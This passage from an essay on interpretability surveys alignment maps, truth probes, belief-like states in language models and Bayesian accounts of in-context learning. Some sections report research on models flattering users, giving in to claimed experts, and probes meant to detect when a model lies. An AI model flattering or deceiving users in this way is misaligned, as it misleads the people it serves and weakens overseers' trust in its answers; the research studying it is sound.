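4. The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
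5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability one, if one ignores the rounding in a real computer. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in principle, because some models can't make every token in their vocabulary the most probable one, but this seems to be rare.

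The three-gate network from the previous section violates the second assumption. It loses information about whether the first and third digits match, so no alignment map, however complicated, could recover it.

Suppose instead that another network solves the same task but keeps all 16 inputs distinct. Someone who wants to show that it compares the first digit with the third could number the inputs from 1 to 16 and choose a map that translates the activations for input n into the pair (n, n). The first number stands for the result of the comparison, which one can look up because the number identifies the input. The second number is the unused remainder.

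An interchange intervention with input 5 as the donor and input 9 as the original produces the pair (5, 9). No input produces this pair on its own, so the map can translate it back into any activations that aren't already assigned to another pair. The algorithm specifies the answer after this swap. By the third assumption, some activations lead the network to that answer, and so do infinitely many others close to them. The map assigns one of these to (5, 9) and does the same for the other 239 mixed pairs. The network now responds to every swap as the algorithm requires. The same construction works for an endless list of texts, because there are always more possible activations than texts.

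The fifth assumption is necessary because a donor may be the same as the original, in which case the swap changes nothing and the network has to give the right answer by itself. In every other case, the map supplies the answer. The map is a lookup table, like Block's machine, which stored whole conversations. The network only has to tell its inputs apart and respond to the states the map selects.

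### Matching a network that has learned nothing

The theorem proves that such maps exist but not that anyone can find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps and compared them with rotations and with maps that used single units.

One experiment used networks whose method was known. They had to judge three pairs of items and answer yes if the first two pairs both matched or the last two both did. If p, q and r stand for matches in the three pairs, the answer is

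(p and q) or (q and r),

which is logically the same as

q and (p or r).

An algorithm for the first formula computes "p and q" and "q and r" as intermediate steps, whereas one for the second computes "q" and "p or r". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. With rotations, the best interchange intervention accuracy in the layer they had trained was close to 100 per cent for the algorithm the network was trained to use, and about 75 or 65 per cent for the other, depending on the network. With the reversible networks, the difference almost disappeared, so someone who used only these more powerful maps couldn't have discovered which algorithm either network had learned.

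The other experiments included networks with random weights. On a version of the "same or different" task with lists of four numbers in place of digits, a complicated enough map reached over 80 per cent on a small network before any training. Sutter and colleagues also tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm's one variable recorded whether the first or second person named does the giving. With reversible networks as maps, the match was perfect for versions of all four models with random weights. The models had 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the beginning.

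A random model doesn't solve the task, so these results fall outside the theorem. They are more troubling than the theorem in one respect, because every test passed through the map, and a map that had learned the task could supply an ability the model lacked, as a powerful probe could.

One notable failure involved another algorithm for the "same or different" task, which stores a copy of the first item. No map got much above 50 per cent for it. A reversible network could reach over 99 per cent on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55 per cent when there were the usual 1,280,000. Sutter and colleagues infer that the network was too small to learn so complicated a map. One would expect this difference if the map worked by memorising cases.

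### Allowing only linear maps

One response is to allow only rotations and other linear maps. In the experiment with the two formulas, rotations correctly identified the algorithm each network had learned. In the largest Pythia model, the fit under a linear map improved roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the eight-layer map fitted equally well throughout training.

This evidence is less decisive than it seems. Training in the formula experiment had put each variable in its own group of units, which made it an easy case for rotations. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps on this evidence but admit they can't formally justify this preference.

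Some networks also store information in ways that rotations would miss. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and learned to repeat it. In these networks, a vector's direction gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's position. Since several positions share one direction, no rotation separates them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no large language model in which a variable needed a non-linear map, but a method that allows only linear maps could not find one.

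The best reason for the linear restriction is that attention heads and the small networks in each layer begin by multiplying the running vector by a matrix. They can therefore easily read something stored along a direction, but they could not use a table of arbitrary assignments. This is a mechanistic fact, though one that holds for every transformer. Geiger and colleagues expect that the right restriction for brains may be quite different. So anyone who adopts the linear restriction has given up the idea that one can match a functional explanation to a system without knowing anything about how the system works.

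### Predicting what happens next

Geiger and colleagues also suggest judging a match by whether it helps to predict behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a child can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, either the explanation was wrong or what she has learned is narrower than the explanation implied.

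Sutter and colleagues ran a test like this. In their main experiment with names, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When they tested on different names, even a complicated map could no longer match the random model. A non-linear map still matched the trained model perfectly, and a linear one matched it fairly well. The random model's perfect score had apparently depended on reusing names from the map's training data.

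The kind of new input matters, however. The small random network that reached 80 per cent was also tested on new inputs, but these were random lists of numbers like the ones used to train the map. A map can thus do well on new examples of a familiar kind without revealing anything the network has learned. A test should change something that the proposed algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the names. The test with new names did this, but it only separated a trained model from a random one. Sutter and colleagues didn't use it to decide between two algorithms for the same trained model, which would be harder.

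Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used internal variables to predict when a model's answers would be correct. After locating the variables with linear maps and interventions, they tested two methods. One checked whether the variables still played their usual causal role on a new input, and the other predicted correctness from the variables' values. Both worked well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they did better than methods that used internal features without regard to their causal effects. In one task, which asks whether a price lies between two numbers, the unfamiliar inputs might give prices in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues summarise the result by saying that models tend to answer correctly when they have fitted the new input to a procedure they already have.

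This is good evidence that finding the right variables has practical value, but it doesn't show that every explanation that generalises needs them. Smolin and Wilder's equation carried over to new questions and subjects, though they never looked inside the models. Someone who only wants to know what a model will do can require an explanation to generalise without requiring any mechanistic facts. But sixteen separate routines could also have passed that test. To support the claim that one internal state guides all the answers, researchers need to know which states the network uses as well as predict the answers correctly.

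### States that do the work

A small circuit described by Geiger and colleagues shows why. It receives the same four digits as before and has two gates. One gate compares the first two digits, but nothing else in the circuit uses its result. The other computes the final answer from all four digits in a single step, and the circuit outputs that answer.

This circuit doesn't seem to answer by comparing two comparisons, but a suitable translation makes it match the high-level model, which does. The translation defines the missing comparison, between the last two digits, as whether the two gates agree. For the input (1,1,1,0), the first gate gives 1 and the second gives 0, so they disagree, and the last two digits are different. Setting the first comparison to "same" under this translation requires holding the first gate at 1 and replacing the second gate's rule with one that compares only the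 last two digits. The circuit then behaves as the high-level model predicts, but only because the intervention changed how its second gate works.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that even this circuit implements the three-gate model. With the translation, we know how to control the circuit in terms of the comparisons, and many philosophers think an explanation should provide this kind of control. They likewise read Sutter and colleagues' theorem as guaranteeing that a network that performs a task can be manipulated through the concepts of any algorithm for that task. They add that if we also want to know how a system will behave in new situations or how it will learn, the variables have to belong to states that the system itself relies on.

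The stricter requirement seems right for explanations by belief. When we say that Ana went to the supermarket because she believed the bakery was closed, we mean that a state she was already in helped to send her there. The result of the circuit's first gate doesn't help to produce anything unless someone intervenes. Harding's condition that a system must use the information in a representation should therefore concern what happens when the system runs undisturbed. Geiger and colleagues think this circuit satisfies the condition, so whether a system meets it can depend on how one reads "use".

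Researchers can test the stricter version, as Steele and colleagues did when they removed the belief router from otherwise undisturbed models. The requirement is clearly mechanistic, since it concerns what produces the answer inside the network, but it doesn't demand a full account of the mechanism. An explanation can cite the router even though Steele and colleagues don't know how the attention heads use it.

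Piccinini and Craver are therefore right that a functional explanation of a network's internal states includes a claim about the network's mechanism, and that this claim can be false even if every prediction about ordinary behaviour is correct. Weiskopf is also right that such a state can be spread across the whole network, and that we can explain behaviour by the state's role without listing everything that carries it. They would still disagree about whether describing the heads would complete this explanation or answer a different question, and no experiment on a network seems likely to settle that.

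### What mechanistic explanations need in return

A researcher who didn't know what to explain would have no reason to start with any particular one of Llama's 70 billion weights. Kästner and Crook's advice to start with sub-functions avoids this problem. Williams and colleagues likewise point out that the search for a mechanism usually begins with a description of what it does, so they think the common contrast between "behavioural" and "mechanistic" research is misleading. Studies of behaviour can also narrow the search later. Unusual inputs and patterns of mistakes may reveal that a model uses one procedure rather than another, just as a child who forgets to carry when adding makes different mistakes from one who loses count on her fingers.

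A functional description also helps to decide what counts as a part. When researchers train a sparse autoencoder with more units, several units that respond to narrow subjects may replace one that responded to a broader subject. Many regard this as a flaw because they assume that the network has one true set of parts, which Williams and colleagues doubt. Biologists choose to study a cell, an organ or a whole animal depending on what they want to explain, and none of these is the only correct choice. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a division of a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does.

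There can be several good ways to divide a network into parts, but researchers need to test each one on cases that its inventors didn't use. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that an unrestricted map lets people control a network in terms of any algorithm they like, so control alone doesn't show that a division is good. Testing on new cases can expose a bad one. The random model, for example, stopped matching the algorithm as soon as the names changed.

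An experimental result also sometimes makes sense only with a functional description. When Prakash and colleagues made a swap between two stories, Llama answered "beer", which was wrong for both. They could recognise this as evidence of a mechanism because they had already proposed that the model keeps track of which drink came first. Without such a hypothesis, they would have had every reason to think that the swap had simply damaged the model.

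## Do language models contain states that play the role of belief?

Explaining a network's behavior by its beliefs requires a state that the network itself relies on. Researchers have searched networks' activations for such states since about 2022. Their findings can be compared against four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The clearest success so far comes from a small network that predicts moves in a board game.

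### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on millions of games, each written as a list of the squares played. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

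Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong about a fifth of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, but a probe that powerful might have computed the board state rather than read it from the network. An intervention removed most of this doubt. They adjusted the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its computation. The network predicted the moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

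Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found why the linear probes had done badly. The network represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, so its representation of a black disc changes whenever the turn moves to the other player. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black if s × t is 1 and white if it is −1.

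Suppose the activations carry s and t along separate directions. A linear probe can then compute only a score of the form as + bt + c. To identify black discs, the probe must give a positive score both when s and t are 1 and when they are −1, and those two scores add up to 2c. To identify white discs, it must give a negative score in the other two cases, and those scores also add up to 2c. Since 2c can't be both positive and negative, no linear probe can read the colour reliably. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes classified more than 99 per cent of squares correctly, and adding a single direction to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner.

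A probe can therefore fail because researchers tested for the wrong property. Anyone who tested this network for uniformity using the labels "black" and "white" would have found a code that reversed with every move, and might have concluded that the network kept no stable record of the board. With the right labels, the record is accurate and works the same way throughout the game, and the network uses it. It's still a very limited sort of belief, if it is one at all, because the record covers one subject and has one use, and nothing in the network distinguishes taking a position to be real from considering it.

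### The first truth probes

A language model covers too many subjects for researchers to build a separate probe for each, so they have mostly looked for a single internal feature that distinguishes what the model treats as true from what it treats as false.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks, called probes, to classify short statements as true or false from the activations of two models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B. The statements covered cities, animals and other simple topics. The probes classified between 71 and 83 per cent of them correctly, depending on the model. The statements contained no negations, and the same probes failed Herrmann and Levinstein's test on negated sentences, even after some training on other negated sentences.

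Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. Their probe gave the statements probabilities p₁ and p₂, and training adjusted it to minimise

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises a probe that gives both statements 0.5. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right about four percentage points more often than the models' own answers. But it relied on coherence alone, so a probe could satisfy the formula equally well by tracking any property that exactly one statement in each pair has.

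Marks and Tegmark (2023) added interventions in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave Llama 2 models statements about Spanish words, the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers, found activations that affected whether the models judged a statement true, and trained linear probes on them. When they moved the activations along the direction the probes had found, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the models use the information the probes detect, although a belief should affect much more than judgments about whether a statement is true.

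The direction carried over from some kinds of sentence to others, but not to all. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published accuracies with those of a classifier that had only the wording of each sentence. Probes trained on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences were right 7 per cent of the time in the model with 13 billion parameters and 55 per cent of the time in the one with 70 billion. The wording classifier was wrong every time, presumably because a high number at the start suggests a true sentence in the first set and a false one in the second. Both probes did better than that, but the larger model's was only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the smaller model's was far below it.

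*Truth Is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offered an explanation of the failures with negation. In models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, activations separated true from false statements along two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

h = m + τg + τpn

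where m is an average, g is a general truth direction, and n is a direction that reverses under negation. True and false affirmative sentences differ along g + n, so a probe trained on them points that way. True and false negated sentences differ along g − n. How well the probe separates them depends on

(g + n)·(g − n) = |g|² − |n|²

If g is longer than n, the probe also works on negated sentences. If they are equally long, it can't separate true negated sentences from false ones, and if n is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true. Bürger and colleagues used g to build a probe that worked on both affirmative and negated sentences and classified statements as true or false with about 94 per cent accuracy.

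### How far a truth direction carries over

Different layers of a single model can show all three outcomes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each probe by how often it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect and 0 means the probe always rates the false statement higher.

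A probe trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, it scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and only began to work well in the middle layers. Layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, is in this transition, where g and n explain about equal shares of the difference between true and false statements.

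The early layers may encode only that "Paris" and "France" go together. A probe that relied on this association would correctly label "Paris is in France" true, but it would also label "Paris is not in France" true and "Paris is not in Australia" false. A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences would see nearly perfect accuracy at layer 4 and could not tell that the probe wasn't detecting truth.

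Poulis and colleagues also tested harder statements. Probes did well on single sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, and the direction learned from these sums at layer 25 transferred to simple facts about cities with an average score of 0.96. The two kinds of statement seem to share little wording, so this transfer is good evidence for a common state. The direction did much worse when statements required several steps. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

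The counting tasks gave a more informative result, which counts against uniformity. In each task, the model judges a statement such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", with two cities listed in one task and five in the other. A probe trained on pairs of cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. If both probes had failed, the model might not have represented the answer for the longer lists at all. The second probe's success shows that the activations do carry information about the answer, but along a different direction from the one used for pairs.

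When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, Poulis and colleagues found truth directions for simple facts that were almost perpendicular to those they had found without a question. Different wordings of the question gave very similar directions. A model may process a sentence differently when asked to judge it than when only reading it, much as someone can proofread a page without considering whether it's true. The study doesn't compare the probes' outputs with the models' answers, and it covers only models with up to 9 billion parameters.

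Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, had better results with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used five kinds of statement:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, about what follows from what
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, about conduct that people generally approve of or condemn

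A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

They also criticise the usual way of comparing directions. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, so two probes may differ mainly in ways that never affect a verdict. The ordinary angle between two probes accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while a measure that gave more weight to the directions with more variation accounted for 98 per cent. The nearly perpendicular directions in Poulis and colleagues' study, which used the ordinary angle, may therefore exaggerate the effect of asking a question. (The probes did transfer much less well in some layers, so the effect is not just an artefact of the measure.)

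Ying and colleagues conclude that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality. They trained a probe on all their kinds of data together, removed the direction it found, and repeated the process, which yielded several general directions. After removing these, they could still find directions that worked for one kind of statement but barely worked for the rest.

Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along each of the specific directions and the general one while the model chose between right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5 per cent, and the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. These effects were small and mostly changed the model's confidence in answers it already favoured. The general direction came partly from data about flattering users,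 which may have made it a poor fit for factual questions.

If the result holds up, the state that best satisfies uniformity is not the one that best satisfies use. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may just be a sum of specific ones, so that a researcher can read it even though the model doesn't rely on it. That would be consistent with Lewis's account, but it would suggest that no single state controls whether the model treats a statement as true.

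### Truth, popular opinion and likely text

A probe's accuracy on settled facts can't show that it detects truth, because most people accept such facts, scientists agree on them and many websites repeat them. The probe might be detecting any of these properties instead. How often a claim appears in text is an especially plausible candidate, because language models are trained to predict text.

A model might also track something close to truth without representing truth itself. Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) argue from small artificial examples that a truth direction can arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model will predict the next sentence better if it tracks which kind of text it is processing. The resulting state might be closer to "this fits a reliable text" than to "this is true".

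To separate these possibilities, researchers need false sentences that many people believe, such as "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", and true sentences that people rarely write, such as "Paris is not in Australia". A probe that labels the first sentence false and the second true can't just be following popularity or frequency.

A better test would be an intervention that shifts the model's activations for the Great Wall sentence along the direction towards "true". If the direction encodes belief, the model should now tell an astronaut on the Moon to look out for the wall, while its estimate of how many people think the wall is visible should stay roughly the same. If the estimate changes and the advice doesn't, the direction encodes popular opinion.

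Scientific agreement is harder to separate from truth, because researchers would need facts that scientists don't yet accept. They could avoid this problem by training a small model on text about an invented world, where most inhabitants repeat an error that their published measurements contradict. Researchers could then check whether the direction matches the majority view or the measurements, and which of the two the model uses to predict a new measurement.

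Ying and colleagues ran two experiments that separate truth from what a user wants to hear. In one, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects a false statement and a true one is scored as the lie. A probe that followed the literal truth should score near 0, and one that followed the user's expectations should score near 1. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored about 0.55, so they followed neither.

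In the other experiment, the model answered a science question on its own, then answered again after a user claiming to be an expert gave a different answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, the usual truth probes again failed to detect a lie. But the model may have been persuaded, as a person might be when someone with a doctorate disagrees, in which case there was no lie to detect.

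But a probe trained on these cases could detect when the model had given in, so the activations do differ in some way. The ordinary truth probes also did better on these cases in models that had not yet been further trained as assistants. In the 70-billion-parameter model, their score was 0.74 before this training and 0.62 after it. Ying and colleagues think the training moves flattery away from other kinds of falsehood in the model's activations, which may help explain why assistants flatter people so much.

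### When the direction reverses during a conversation

If a model believes something, the belief should normally survive a change of subject, a joke or a game. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a truth direction may not survive even a few exchanges. They ran most of their experiments on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

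They trained a linear probe on yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", using the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". If φ is the probe's score for an answer, the margin for a set of questions is the sum of

φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)

over all of them. It is positive when the probe rates the factual answers higher and negative when it has them the wrong way round.

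A user then told the model that it was opposite day and to give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, the margin became negative. The probe had evidently been detecting something like "the right thing to say here", which normally coincides with the truth. So Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it would have to use a direction that stayed the same in both.

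The improved probe failed too. In one test, the model received the script of a conversation in which an assistant describes the spiritual powers of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. The margin stayed positive throughout for general science questions but became negative for questions about chakras. The model's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78 per cent to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions. A conversation about whether the model is conscious also reversed the margin on that subject, and it made little difference whether Gemma had written its side or received it as a script. The effect was weaker in a model with 12 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 4 billion.

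Lampinen and colleagues interpret the model as playing a role. Two further results fit this interpretation better than the idea that Gemma changed its mind, as people sometimes do after hearing nothing but praise of chakras. When the script was an argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speakers took turns, which is more like an actor reading both parts than a believer changing her mind. And when the model had been asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the story left its representations almost unchanged.

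On this reading, the direction represents something like "true according to the present speaker", which is much closer to supposing than to believing. This reading also explains why the fictional statements in Ying and colleagues' study behaved like facts, although a model can also believe that Frodo carries the ring in the book.

Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after the model had received each answer, so their results don't show whether this state helps produce answers or only registers whether an answer fits the conversation so far. They also intervened on activations before the answer, and found that pushing in one direction could have opposite effects at different points in the same conversation, but the states they changed were different from the ones the probe had read.

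How a person acts when her role no longer matters is better evidence of what she believes. An actor playing a faith healer will still call an ambulance if an audience member collapses. After the conversation about chakras, researchers could have a user report chest pain and ask for help. If the model sent the user to a hospital while the probe still rated the claims about chakras as factual, the probe's direction would not represent a belief that guides the model's advice.

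### States available for report and reasoning

Researchers using truth probes start with a property and look for a state that has it. Another approach is to start with what a belief lets its holder do. People can report a belief and use it in reasoning about almost any subject, but they can't do this with everything the brain registers. Philosophers sometimes follow Stephen Stich in calling states that can't be reported or used this widely "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief. An example is whatever lets a listener hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule.

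Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes brain activity that people can describe, control and reason with from the rest. It accompanies *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's Claude models. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory, where it means a place in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many separate processes at once. The study takes no position on whether models have experiences.

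Gurnee and colleagues looked for states that make a model likely to say a particular word, either now or later. A small change to the running vector at one layer alters the final vectors at that position and at every later one. They measured this effect and averaged it over a thousand texts:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Multiplying a running vector by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of the words the vector tends to produce. Because of the averaging, the list includes words the model would output in some conversations even if it won't in this one. Typically about 25 such words are active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

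One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Swaps like this produced the predicted answer for 70 per cent of 50 such prompts.

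To test whether any other state carrying "spider" would have worked as well, they used a separate set of prompts to build a representation of each unspoken step, such as the country that a question refers to indirectly. They split each representation into a part made of these word directions and a remainder that contained most of the variation. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent. When they also held the word directions at their original values, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6 per cent.

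The same swap also works for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent when the prompts asked for those of France. Over a wider range of subjects, however, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

The most informative experiment used passages in Spanish that never mention the language by name. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted into the text.

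So the model registers that the passage is Spanish in at least two ways. It can report the first and use it in many kinds of inference, but it uses the second only to write and check the text. The first plays a large part of the role of belief, a part that truth probes hardly test. The second seems subdoxastic. A probe trained to recognise Spanish could detect either, so finding the information in the activations wouldn't tell researchers which one they had detected.

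A word on the list still isn't a belief. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was at the top of the list, but there is no reason to think Claude believed anything about oranges. The list also doesn't show how the words combine, so Chalmers's objection to lists of active concepts applies to it. Gurnee and colleagues recognise this limitation and suspect that the model organises these concepts in ways their method can't detect.

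Some evidence also bears on attitude. The words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of Claude's turn when it played a character or when a long conversation had drawn it away from its usual manner. They didn't rank high when Claude spoke as itself, and they never did when the version of the model without assistant training was given the same transcripts. This is roughly what we would expect if Claude keeps track of when it is pretending.

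Nobody seems to have looked for such words while a truth direction reverses. If "fictional" became active in Gemma during the conversation about chakras, just as the margin turned negative, that would support the view that the model was playing a role. Gurnee and colleagues' method also works on open models, so the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

The table compares these findings by the four conditions.

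| Finding | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board (Li and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues) | More than 99 per cent of squares | Little direct testing | Good with "mine" and "theirs", poor with "black" and "white" | Strong: edits change the predicted moves |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probes | 71 to 83 per cent | Poor: they fail on negation | Some transfer between simple topics | No evidence |
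| Burns and colleagues' probe | About four points above the models' own answers | The probe's training target, but negation upsets it | Unreliable after long conversations | No evidence |
| Marks and Tegmark's direction | High on many simple statements | Poor between "larger than" and "smaller than" | Partial | Changes verdicts on statements |
| Bürger and colleagues' two directions | About 94 per cent | Good for negation | Similar in several model families, but the balance shifts between layers | No evidence |
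| Poulis and colleagues' layer-by-layer probes | Nearly perfect on simple facts, lower on harder tasks | Good for negation only from the middle layers | Weak for counting, long sums and changed prompts | No evidence |
| Ying and colleagues' general and specific directions | High within each kind of statement | Little direct testing | Good across five kinds of truth, poor for flattery without special training | Small effects from specific directions; the general one did slight harm |
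| Lampinen and colleagues' direction | High before the conversation starts | Verdicts reverse with the speaker | Stable for general facts, not for the conversation's subject | Unknown |
| Gurnee and colleagues' word directions | Often name the right unspoken step | No test | One method for all subjects, less reliable for numbers | Strong for report and flexible inference |

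## How can learning from a prompt be explained?

Researchers mostly use truth probes to find what a model learned in training, but a model also learns from its prompt, without changing its weights. Suppose a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a model from 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities, and "a physicist" would be just as true.

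Researchers explain learning from a prompt in two main ways. Some treat the examples in the prompt as evidence about the task and describe the model as if it updated probabilities by Bayes' rule. Others look for the attention heads that carry information from the examples to the answer.

### Examples as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the first Bayesian explanation, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). They start from the text that models train on. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that infers early on what kind of document it is reading will predict the rest better. When it meets a prompt, it can infer in the same way what the examples have in common. Xie and colleagues call the thing it infers a concept. The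 prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, one concept gets nearly all the weight and settles the answer.

With only two hypotheses, it is easier to work in odds. Suppose a prompt lists reviews of a bakery, each labelled "good" or "bad", and someone may have swapped the labels. Swapped labels are rare, so the odds in their favour start at 1 to 100. Many of the reviews are lukewarm, so each labelled review is only three times as probable if the labels are swapped as if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by three, which means that it adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. After n examples,

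log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + n log 3

The odds that the labels are swapped are 81 to 100 after four examples and 243 to 100 after five, so a swap becomes more likely than not at the fifth example. Anything that multiplied the prior odds by 9 would have the same effect as two examples, and a swap would then become more likely than not at the third. With the original prior, this probability rises from 1 per cent to 3, 8, 21, 45, 71 and 88 per cent over the first six examples. A model that learned like this could seem to grasp the task suddenly even though the evidence had built up at a steady rate.

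Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor can learn from examples in this way even though prompts look unlike its training text, in which biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Its answers become as accurate as possible as the number of examples grows, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than the odd jumps between examples obscure. The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly, that this text has a fairly simple structure, and that the prompt's concept is one of those that generated it. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, the proof therefore doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

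Experiments with small networks fit the explanation well in some respects. Xie and colleagues trained them on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. The networks were more accurate when the prompt contained more examples and when the examples were longer. They failed to learn from examples when the training text came from a single concept, which left nothing to infer, or when the prompt used a concept absent from training.

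Other results in the same experiments need a different explanation. Changing the order of four examples often changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, were slightly worse than the largest transformers at predicting new text of the kind they had trained on. But they learned better from examples, with 96 per cent accuracy against 85. So how well a network has learned its training text doesn't fully determine how well it learns from a prompt.

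The theorem concerns only the mapping from prompts to predictions, so it belongs at Marr's top level. A functional explanation has to add that the examples change an internal state of the model, and that the model's predictions then depend on that state.

### Changing the prior

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) looked for such a state by changing a model's activations as well as its prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements and asked whether each was something it would say. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, all answered as one of five types of person would: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist or someone who believes that life has no meaning.

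Bigelow and colleagues computed a vector for each type by taking the average activations for answers that fit the type and subtracting the average for answers that don't. They then added m times this vector to the model's activations while it ran, a technique called activation steering. The fitting answer was "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so neither the examples nor the vector could work just by making "yes" more probable.

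On their account, examples are evidence and the added vector changes the prior. For N examples, the log odds that the model will answer in character are

log(odds) = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, a measures the effect of the vector, and γ measures how much the examples count. If α is above zero, each further example counts for less than the one before. An ideal reasoner who took the examples to be independent would have an α of zero. Bigelow and colleagues included α because earlier studies had found diminishing returns in language models.

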